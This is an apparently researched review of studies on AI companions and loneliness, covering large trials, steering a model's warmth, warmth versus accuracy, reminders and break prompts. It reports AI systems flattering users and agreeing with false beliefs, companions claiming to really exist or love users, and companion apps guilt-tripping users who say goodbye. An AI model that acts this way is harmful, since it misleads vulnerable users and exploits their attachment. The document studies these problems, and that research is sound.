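The largest experiment so far is also the least favourable to AI. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants.

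By the end of the study, the people assigned to talk to AI were lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group. They also reported feeling more depressed and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time with friends and family in person, although they had found the conversations pleasant.

The *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), which fixed the hypotheses and methods in advance, suggested two ways this could happen. Talking about personal problems every day might encourage people to dwell on them, and convenient conversation with AI might replace less convenient conversation with people. A chatbot that takes the user's side in every quarrel could also make it harder to reconcile. Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations with AI might leave someone slightly less inclined to go out or have dinner with another person.

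With a sample this large, a statistically clear effect can still be small. According to the plan, even 8,000 people would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. The trial also tested telling people to talk to AI every day, which is different from people turning to a companion when they feel the need. Someone who wouldn't normally discuss their marriage with ChatGPT may get nothing from doing so on request. Participants could choose any AI tool, and the plan gave general assistants such as ChatGPT as examples, so the result may not apply to companions designed to be caring. However, most people who seek emotional support from AI use general assistants.

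De Freitas cites a longer trial that did find a benefit. Over six weeks, students who used a wellness companion became less lonely than a control group that received nothing. The improvement might partly reflect the attention and novelty of taking part. Still, the trial is a reason not to treat the French result as conclusive, particularly for an app built to support well-being.

### What a year of surveys can show

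The longest study is Folk and Dunn's twelve-month survey, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). In it, loneliness and social use of chatbots each seemed to increase the other. Folk and Dunn did not assign participants to use chatbots, so the argument that each causes the other rests on the order of events.

Studies of this kind use a cross-lagged analysis. In its simplest form, it consists of two equations that link each survey to the one before:

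later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier chatbot use + other influences

later chatbot use = *c* × earlier chatbot use + *d* × earlier loneliness + other influences

The terms *a* and *c* account for lonely people tending to stay lonely and chatbot users tending to remain users. The terms of interest are *b* and *d*, which link each variable to the later level of the other. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally lonely in January, but Ana talks to a chatbot most evenings and Ben never does. If people like Ana are lonelier than people like Ben by May, *b* is positive. Ana's loneliness in January cannot explain the difference, because Ben had the same score. Some versions also compare people with their own usual level, which removes stable differences such as shyness.

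The method cannot control for causes that change between surveys. If Ana's partner moved out in December, she might have started chatting to fill the evenings, then grown lonelier over the spring as mutual friends drifted away. The data would show her chatbot use coming before the extra loneliness, even though the separation caused both. Surveys four months apart would also miss relief that lasts only an evening.

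Folk and Dunn found a link between chatbot use and later loneliness on only one of their two measures, a single question about emotional isolation. Either measure is defensible. The single question is noisy, while the broader scale of social connection is more stable but therefore less likely to detect a harmful effect.

De Freitas adds that the study did not compare AI with anything else, such as watching television, which might precede loneliness just as well. Hedrih reports the researchers' theory that easy conversations with chatbots crowd out more rewarding ones with people. The experiments support this theory better than the survey does. In France, people told to talk to AI saw less of their friends, and in the American trial, people who stopped using it saw more of other people.

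### Why the short and long studies disagree

| Study | Participants | Length | Compared with | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 296 | 15 minutes | Sitting alone, YouTube or a stranger | Fell 0.25 SD straight after the chat |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 | 7 days | Daily questionnaire only | Fell 0.20 SD after a chat, with no build-up |
| Li | 296 | 2 weeks | Texting a peer or a one-sentence journal | No better than the journal |
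| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks without AI | One day without AI | Fell 0.10 SD more without AI |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Word games | No clear difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Usual routine | Rose with AI |
| Folk and Dunn | More than 2,000 | 12 months | No assigned comparison | Rose after increased use, on one of two measures |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from when they measured how people felt. The studies that favour companions mostly did so minutes after a chat, while the others did so days or weeks into the habit. Both sets of findings can be true, since someone who chats every night may feel better for a couple of hours and still wake up as lonely as before.

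Suppose a man feels less lonely after talking to an AI companion each evening, but is as lonely as before by the next day. A questionnaire at the end of the month would show no benefit, even though he had thirty better evenings. A limit that took those evenings away would deprive him of relief that most of the longer trials were not designed to detect. How much he would lose depends on how long the relief lasts. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness straight after each chat and not again until the next day, so the relief could have worn off within ten minutes or lasted until bedtime.

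How much a companion appears to help also depends on the comparison group. Sitting alone for 15 minutes without a phone made people lonelier, so almost any company looks good by comparison. Word games are a much tougher comparison because they are absorbing. The right comparison depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. Someone awake at 3 a.m. may otherwise be alone, while a student in a hall of residence at dinner time would probably be with other students.

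The evidence suggests that spending less time with AI would do little lasting harm to people with reasonably full social lives and might help them slightly. It does not similarly support making the AI colder. None of the longer studies above varied the chatbot's warmth, and the short study that did found that people got far less relief from the plain version.

### Older adults and people with very little company

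Hardly any of this evidence comes from severely isolated people. The online workers in the one-week trial had an average loneliness score of about 37 out of 100 before their chats. In the French team's pilot study, the median score was 5 on a scale from 3 to 9. A large general sample will include some people who see almost nobody, but they are too small a share to affect the average much.

Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because he mentions no comparison group that went without the chatbot. In the one-week trial by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness also fell among people who only answered questions about it. People may also join such a programme when they feel at their worst, and some of them would have improved anyway.

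Research on earlier technologies is also inconclusive. De Freitas and colleagues cite reviews that found no significant reduction in loneliness from robot pets, but also several more promising studies of older adults.

Elizabeth Dunn, senior author of the trial with first-year students, told UBC News that AI companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly, because students have many opportunities to meet others. Nobody has tested this well. Advice to text a stranger or call a friend is sound for most of the people in these trials, but a housebound widow who has outlived her friends may not have those options. Developers have little basis in the average results for assuming that an AI companion does her no good.

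## How warm to make the system

The trial by Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth, unlike the longer experiments on loneliness. They made five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to openly affectionate, and had about 2,000 British adults each talk to one version for a month. People found the warmer versions more appealing and grew more attached to them, but by the end of the month the extra warmth had not measurably improved their well-being.

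### A dial inside the model

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations, instead of written instructions. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in many layers before it produces the next word. A trait such as friendliness corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations, so pushing the activations in that direction makes the model friendlier.

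To find the direction, the researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one reserved. They then adjusted a list of numbers, *v*, until adding it to the activations made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the reserved reply more likely. During a conversation, they applied it at one of the model's middle layers:

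new activations = original activations + λ × *v*

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength. At 0 the model, Meta's Llama 3.1, behaves as usual. At +1 it jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have had its own experiences, and shows signs of caring about the relationship. At −1 it avoids all of this. If a user describes a horrible day at work, the model might say at +1 that it had been hoping to hear from them and hates to think of them upset, while at −1 it might list ways to manage stress.

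A steering vector gives finer control than written instructions and is harder for users to undo. In one test, simulated users asked the model, partway through a chat, to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. Models following written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model, at settings slightly stronger than those in the trial, shifted by less than 0.25. A developer who relies on instructions to keep a companion reserved should therefore expect some users to override them by asking.

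Turning up the warmth dial also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) similarly found that steering vectors work as roughly linear controls for personality but also change other traits. People who talked to the warmer versions probably got more flattery along with the affection, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

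### Four weeks at five settings

Of the 2,028 people who joined the trial, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the final session. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned them to a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with about 400 people at each setting. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half were randomly assigned to discuss personal matters such as health, work and relationships, and the other half to debate government policy. Half of the participants also had a model that remembered earlier conversations, but remembering made little difference to most outcomes.

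In a second experiment, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. People were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, so comparisons between one session and twenty are only suggestive. Comparisons between settings within each experiment are much more reliable.

The main results compare the two relationship-seeking settings with the two reserved ones. The differences are in points out of 100, except in the last two rows.

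| Outcome | Difference with warmer versions | How it changed over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The advantage shrank |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | The advantage shrank |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The difference stayed about the same |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose, and faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell, and faster with warmer versions |
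| Mood straight after a chat | +2.5 | The benefit shrank |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after only |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (interval −0.05 to 0.05) | Measured before and after only |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (interval −0.02 to 0.10) | Measured before and after only |

People found the model most engaging, grew most attached to it and most wanted AI companionship in future when its warmth setting, λ, was 0.5. All three were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because people are put off by a machine that gushes or talks about its childhood. A developer who tones down an effusive companion could therefore make it more attractive and increase users' attachment to it. To reduce attachment, the developer would have to set λ well below 0.5.

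Ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to that setting. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and relationship-seeking scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28.

### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes between liking something, the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may want to play more every month while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this pattern in people's responses to AI.

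After every chat, participants rated how likeable and engaging the model had been. At the first session, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the warmer versions and rose by 0.19 for the reserved ones.

The researchers' main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, people rated how strongly they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Their ratings rose in every group, by roughly 2.5 points a week at λ = +1 and 1.3 at λ = −1.

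Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also falls and attachment also grows in a good marriage. They see a difference in that people in a healthy relationship usually feel better understood over time, while participants felt less understood, with the steepest decline among those using the warmer versions. That is a reason for concern, though "wanting" may be too strong a word for what the researchers measured. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people also feel sad at the end of a holiday without being dependent on it. Even in the twentieth session, participants found the warm versions more engaging than the reserved ones.

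The researchers' second test did not depend on what participants said they felt. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to their AI. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing for the extra time. 44% said goodbye, and their separation distress was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left without doing so. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session.

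Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version (λ = −1), 15.8% felt worse towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. This is a small group, perhaps 25 people, if about equal numbers said goodbye at each setting. But they had chosen to spend their own time on a farewell, and the model could give them only a formal reply. A developer who wants a reserved companion could avoid most of these reactions by stopping at λ = −0.5.

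Warmth also affected what people believed about AI. Participants with the warmer versions rated their AI 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a tool-to-friend scale, and their belief that AI systems are actually conscious was 4.9 points higher. A single session did not change that belief. The increase matters because some Replika users stayed with a companion that distressed them because they were concerned for its feelings.

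### One extra dependency profile in 23 people

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their liking and wanting changed over the month. Both rose for 45.2% and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% liked it less but were sadder each week when the chats ended, a pattern the researchers call a dependency profile.

The effect of warmth on this profile can be expressed as a number needed to harm, an epidemiological term for how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected. The number was 23 for the warmer versions compared with the reserved ones, based on an odds ratio of 1.28.

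An odds ratio compares odds instead of percentages, so the conversion takes a few steps. Suppose 21% of people with a reserved AI fit the profile. This baseline is illustrative but consistent with the published figures.

1. The odds with a reserved AI are 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266.
2. The odds with a warm AI are 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
3. Converted back into a share, that is 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or 25.4%.
4. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23.

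If 100 people switched from a reserved AI to a warm one, four or five more of them would fit the profile, on top of the 21 or so who would have fitted it anyway.

The estimate is shaky because its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only harm. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.05, so a true effect close to zero is hard to exclude. The result was stronger in a comparison between people who discussed personal matters with a warm AI and people who debated policy with a reserved one (odds ratio 1.70, number needed to harm 11). This comparison is closer to how people use companions, but it combines the effects of topic and warmth.

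"Harm" is also a strong word for the outcome. The profile depends only on the direction of two trends, so a person whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly would count. It doesn't require lost sleep, neglected friends or failed attempts to stop, and it is not a diagnosis. The review of 12 studies that Dolan describes found that involvement with chatbots varies widely, and much of this group could be at the mild end.

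Strong attachment and disruption to daily life may not occur in the same people. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 248,830 Reddit posts and identified ten roles that companions play, such as soulmate, coach and guardian. Users who described a soulmate or romantic partner often seemed strongly attached, but signs that a companion was disrupting daily life or offline relationships were more common when it acted as a coach (25%) or guardian (19%). These are inferences from what users chose to post, so the percentages are weak evidence about users in general. Still, a developer who banned romance but kept an always-available life coach might reduce attachment without helping the people whose lives are most disrupted.

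### What a month of warmth did for well-being

Participants answered questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score. Warmth had no detectable effect on either score.

The interval for emotional health rules out an average effect larger than 0.05 SD in either direction. The interval for social health extends to 0.10 SD in favour of the warmer versions. A reserved design might therefore slightly reduce the average adult's social health, but the data are equally consistent with no reduction.

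The social score has a weakness as a measure for judging limits, because it combines loneliness and contact with other people. If a warm companion made a man feel less lonely but he also stopped ringing his brother, the two changes would affect the score in opposite directions, and it might hardly change.

The topic of conversation affected emotional health slightly more than the AI's warmth did. People who discussed personal matters ended the month 0.06 SD worse off than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, the policy debaters did 0.09 SD better and those who discussed personal matters did about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations with AI did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful. A limit on warmth would not stop people from having those conversations. People may also gain less from discussing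 their feelings on a fixed schedule than when they need to.

These results seem to conflict with the 15-minute experiment in which a caring chatbot relieved loneliness far more than a plain assistant. Part of the explanation is timing, since that experiment measured loneliness straight after the chat. Kirk and colleagues also found that people were in a better mood straight after talking to the warmer versions, but this effect faded over the weeks. The other part is probably that the plain assistant was colder than the reserved versions in the month-long trial. In the short experiment, the caring chatbot scored about 46 points higher than the plain assistant for making people feel heard. In the trial, the warmer versions scored only about 10 points higher than the reserved ones for making people feel understood. The two studies asked different questions, but the reserved versions seem to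 have kept much more of what people value in a conversation than the plain assistant did.

### Voice and topic in the OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the other large trial that changed a chatbot's manner. Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (open-ended, personal or non-personal).

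Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use, according to the revised paper. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, whichever version they had.

Many accounts still repeat a more striking result from the first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In that version, both voices appeared to go with less loneliness and dependence than text, at least among people who did not use them heavily. The differences were small (coefficients of −0.03 for loneliness and −0.11 for dependence with the engaging voice), and they came from an analysis that held daily use constant. But the voices changed daily use, which averaged 4.4 minutes with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Holding constant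 something that the treatment has altered loses the fair comparison that random assignment provided, so the revised result is the better guide.

Even so, the trial is a poor test of warmth. Software that classified the messages found empathy in 47% of ChatGPT's replies in text, 43% with the engaging voice and 29% with the neutral one, so the text version was the most empathetic in its wording. About 14% of the engaging voice's messages also ignored the user's boundaries, compared with 3% in text. Comparing the two voices comes closest to a test of warmth, but they differed in both wording and sound.

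Even the heavy use in this finding was modest. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Cathy Fang, the lead author, said in AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) that it remains unclear whether use causes loneliness or the reverse. Both this finding and the two-week trial without AI by Zhao and colleagues concern how much people use AI, not how warm it is.

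### Isolated people and people who already have a companion

These trials offer developers some reassurance about giving a reserved system to the average adult who is just starting to use an AI. Using one for a month did not measurably harm well-being, and people found it as helpful as a warmer version and became less attached to it. They enjoyed it somewhat less, and their mood after each chat was slightly worse than with the warmer version.

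Isolated people could still benefit substantially even with an average effect this close to zero. Suppose warmth improved social health by 0.4 SD for one adult in ten and did nothing for everyone else. The average would rise by 0.04 SD, which is what Kirk and colleagues found. The same average could come from a tiny benefit for everybody or from chance. They recruited a cross-section of the population and did not design the trial to tell these possibilities apart.

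The OpenAI and MIT trial has the same gap. Fang told AI Frontiers that a future study could select people with severe loneliness or depression and include a group that does not use AI. In her trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. The first version of the paper reported one tentative result about more vulnerable people. Among participants who already scored high for dependence after a week, those with the engaging voice ended up less dependent than those with text. This is weak evidence, because it came from one of many comparisons and the revised paper reports no significant effects of voice. But it does not support the common assumption that dependent users need a colder chatbot.

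Neither trial made a warm AI colder partway through, so their results don't show how people would react if a companion they already loved became colder.

### Warmth and accuracy

Another argument for limiting warmth, separate from attachment, is that a model that learns to sound kind may also learn to soften hard truths, as people who want to be kind often do. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

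Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite real chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They trained language models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers on medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions.

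The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. Warm models were also more likely to agree with mistakes, making 11 points more errors than the originals when the user stated a false belief with the question. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

The training process itself does not seem to cause the extra errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower. Written instructions to be warm also tended to reduce accuracy, but by less than warmth training did, and not in every case. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and mostly on broad knowledge, and they refused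 harmful requests just as often. A developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the drop in accuracy.

This matters for people in distress because they are the ones who mention sadness. A woman who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and adds that she has been crying all week, needs the right answer at least as much as anyone else. However, it is unclear how often real users combine sadness, a factual question and a mistaken belief. The models also date from 2024, and companies may now train a companion's personality more carefully.

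A lonely user is more likely to hold a mistaken belief about a friend than about a fact such as the shape of the Earth. Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that warm models also agree too readily when people ask for personal advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 3,075 people, including one experiment that lasted three weeks, and found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. If someone with only two friends decides that one is avoiding her, and her AI companion agrees, she may lose that friend.

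A companion can be warm and still be honest, just as a good therapist can be kind and still tell a patient that they are wrong. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training models on examples of disagreement that is "warm but honest". They leave open whether models trained this way would keep both qualities. If it works, it would be better than making companions less warm in general, because users would still get comfort without the flattery. In the meantime, developers can at least test accuracy with messages from users who sound upset.

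### Fixed settings and settings that users choose

A developer can set one level of warmth for everybody or let people choose. Kirk and colleagues note that large AI companies already let users select a tone, from warm and friendly to professional or robotic. The researchers classed 56% of participants as enthusiasts for humanlike AI and 44% as sceptics, based on what they said before the experiments began. A single setting would disappoint many people in one group or the other.

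Neither trial let people pick their own setting, so there is no direct evidence on which approach leaves them better off. The results do show two problems with choice. People judge a companion mostly by their first few conversations, when warmth is most attractive, so they may choose more of it than they will enjoy a month later. They also tended to prefer the moderately warm version, which produced the most attachment, so many will probably settle near that setting if they choose freely. Models trained on people's reactions to single conversations will drift towards it too.

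A fixed reserved setting avoids both problems, but it also applies to people who have nobody else to talk to, and the trials provide the least evidence about them. The setting may also fail, since users can often get a model to ignore its instructions.

A reasonable compromise is to start new users at a mildly reserved setting, around λ = −0.5, and let adults make it warmer. The developer could ask users about the setting again after a few weeks, when the novelty has worn off and they know better what they want. Some behavior should stay the same whatever tone a user picks. A companion that calls someone "love" can still tell them they have misread a friend's message, and it never needs to claim that it was lonely while they were away.

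## Reminders, time limits and messages that discourage leaving

Developers can also limit how a session runs and ends without changing the companion's warmth. They can remind users that they are talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break, or stop the companion from pressing them to stay. All three limits are meant to reduce users' reliance on the companion without cutting off access to it. The evidence is much better for the third than for the other two.

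### The case for reminding users that a chatbot is not human

Supporters of reminders believe people become dependent on a companion partly because they forget it is an AI. *Tool or Companion?* argues that simulated empathy and personality exploit the human habit of seeing minds in things, and that emotional reliance grows as the boundary between tool and companion erodes. An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during sensitive conversations instead of a single notice at the start. New York already requires companion apps to remind users at least every three hours.

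The three-week Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano gives this reasoning mixed support. People who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, but those who saw it that way were also the most likely to say it had helped them. A reminder that made Replika seem less human might therefore also reduce how much users felt it helped them.

The argument for correcting what users believe about a companion's feelings is better. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who wrote, "I know this is an AI, a program, a machine", but who still worried about what would happen to the companion if their conversations stopped. Telling this user that Replika is an AI would add nothing, but learning that the program doesn't get lonely between conversations might be a relief. New York's required wording comes closer to this because it also includes a statement that the companion cannot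 feel human emotion.

Some companions contradict reminders that they aren't real. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman's companion told her that it "truly existed". Another woman's companion promised to find her if it ever entered the real world, and she concluded that it "probably really did love me". Messages like these work against a notice at the top of the screen saying that the companion isn't real, so a developer would do better to stop the companion from sending them.

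### Why a reminder may hurt a lonely user

Linnea Laestadius, who led the earlier study of Replika forum posts, and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against mandatory reminders in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They drew on research about attachment and self-disclosure but did not test reminders.

According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, the researchers first argue that users already know their companion is artificial. They cite several studies in which people knew this and became strongly attached anyway. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that very few of the users in her ongoing research are unaware that their companion is artificial.

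They also argue that people may confide in a chatbot because it is not human and won't tease them or repeat what they said at work. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so reminding users that the chatbot is not human could lead them to disclose more and become more attached. Campos-Castillo adds in *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), that companion platforms do not have therapists' legal duties of confidentiality.

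Finally, a reminder may hurt the user. Some users take comfort from a companion but feel sad knowing it is artificial, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about people who feel they have nobody else. They also suggest that a reminder could, in extreme cases, encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the companion in its own world. They base this on a message from one young person who died. The message is a reason to word reminders carefully, but it does not show that reminders cause such thoughts.

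The argument about confiding is less convincing than the argument about sadness. If users already know that they are talking to a machine, it is hard to see why a reminder would make them disclose more. But being reminded of a familiar fact can still hurt, as it would for a widower who was repeatedly reminded that his wife is dead.

### What an AI label changes

Experiments on AI labels show that people value the same words less when they think a machine wrote them. In a study described in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants wrote about a difficult situation and received a reply from a person or an AI. The researchers varied the label independently of who wrote the reply, so some labels were false. Replies written by AI made people feel more heard, but replies labelled as AI got lower ratings. When the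 labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by the AI and the human, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. The AI's more supportive wording seems to have made up for the label.

People's preferences also affect how they respond to emotional support from an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Everyone knew which they had been given. After a five-minute text conversation, the 944 people in the analysis rated the AI as more empathetic than the human only if they had said they preferred an AI. In ratings by a language model, the AI's replies were equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted an AI, so the difference lay in how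 people received them.

This suggests that reminders affect lonely users differently depending on why they use a chatbot. A reminder that they are talking to a chatbot probably does little harm to people who prefer one because it doesn't judge them, but it reminds people who want a person and have only a chatbot of what they are missing. This is an inference from short conversations between strangers, and no one seems to have tested repeated reminders on isolated people who already have an AI companion.

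Of the people who knowingly talked to an AI, 70.1% said afterward that they would choose one for their next emotional conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Some would have chosen an AI anyway, but participants were randomly assigned, so the conversation itself caused the gap. Telling people they are talking to an AI therefore seems to protect them only weakly against growing reliance.

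The best test of a constant on-screen label is a study of political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that tried to change their minds about a policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a notice before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

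| What people saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label and banner | 13.1 |
| AI label, banner and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label also did not meaningfully change how warmly people felt about the chatbot. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% of the group without a label falsely remembered seeing one. Revealing the chatbot's instructions halved its influence and made people rate it about five points colder.

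A short argument about policy is very different from a nightly conversation with a companion, so this result cannot rule out that a banner hurts some lonely users. It does suggest that a banner will have little effect, good or bad, on most people. A notice about the company's interests, such as "This app earns more when you chat for longer", might have a larger effect, though that could also wear off with repetition.

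Developers could explain plainly at sign-up that the companion is an AI, have it answer honestly whenever someone asks, and correct users who fear that it suffers when they are away. Routine reminders can wait while a user is upset. Laestadius wants research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, not an end to all of them.

### Break prompts and forced stops

A break prompt is meant to interrupt a habit so that the user decides whether to continue, while a forced stop takes that decision away. There appears to be no trial of either in AI companions, so the nearest evidence comes from social media and work tools.

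*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) reviews earlier research on time limits, lockouts, delays and reminders of the user's own goals on social media. These had some success in reducing distraction and mindless scrolling and helping people use apps more deliberately, but they also annoyed and frustrated users.

The benefits of limiting scrolling may not carry over to AI companions. Losing a listener halfway through describing a miscarriage is worse than missing another video. Many people also wish they scrolled less, whereas a lonely user may have opened the companion on purpose and be getting what they wanted from it. If limits do help, they are most likely to help people who chat out of habit.

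Chen and Gero considered making people wait for each reply from an ordinary chatbot, but dropped the idea because a long delay seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and risked feeling like a punishment. Instead, they tested six smaller obstacles on 24 people doing writing tasks. One hid the chatbot's answer and revealed it for 15 seconds at a time. All six made the tasks slower and more demanding, though people also felt that the finished text was more their own. These findings are useful for essay writing but are weak evidence about people looking for comfort.

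The timing of a reminder affects how people respond to it. *FocusBuddy* (2026) tested a virtual pet, displayed on a water bottle, that prompts desk workers to take breaks. Eight of the 20 participants complained about prompts that arrived at a bad moment, such as during a presentation. One participant ignored two prompts while stuck on a hard problem, then got up at the third, which came just after they had solved it.

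The pet also looked sad when people skipped a break, and one participant said this made a ten-minute delay "feel like a penalty". A companion app could easily repeat this mistake by having the companion itself ask the user to rest, because a user who wanted to keep talking would feel they were letting it down.

Zhao and colleagues found a small benefit from giving up AI for two weeks. A prompt that users can dismiss in a second is unlikely to reduce their use nearly as much.

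### A two-hour prompt for two different users

Suppose an app suggests a break after two hours of continuous chat. Ravi is using it to role-play a bank robbery with three fictional accomplices while his housemates cook downstairs. The reminder spoils the scene, but he notices that he is hungry and goes down to eat. The interruption does him very little harm and may do him some good.

Marta lives alone and has been talking to her companion since 11 p.m. because she can't sleep after her sister's funeral. At 1 a.m. she sees the same message. She may ignore it or feel that even the companion has had enough of her. If the app locks until morning, she has nobody to talk to until her friends wake up. She might fall asleep, which would probably be better than two more hours of chatting, or lie awake feeling worse, and the timer can't detect which.

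A two-hour limit also misses many of the people it is meant to protect. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. A man who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every evening instead of ringing his friends would never see the prompt, although he may have a bigger problem than Ravi.

A better prompt would wait for a pause in the conversation, be easy to postpone, and suggest something the user can do at that hour. A lockout at night is hard to justify for an adult with no other company. Developers can also restrict the companion instead of the user. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes Lita, a companion that could start conversations. A separate check blocked its opening message if the user had just ended a chat, had left three messages unanswered, or would receive it late at night for no urgent reason. Such rules don't stop users from talking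 to the companion when they want to, but only ten people at one company used Lita, which is too few to show whether the rules prevent overuse.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Bans on guilt, neediness and fear of missing out apply when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited how six popular apps respond at that point. They had GPT-4o play the user 200 times per app, each time exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Two people checked each reply for emotional manipulation.

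| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, which had none, is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. It shows that an app can offer emotional support without making it hard to leave.

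The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, and the second most common was to imply that the companion would suffer. The simulated user was always new, so the audit does not show how companions treat people who have used them for a year. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether developers added this behaviour deliberately or it came from how they trained their models.

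### Why people stay after a manipulative goodbye

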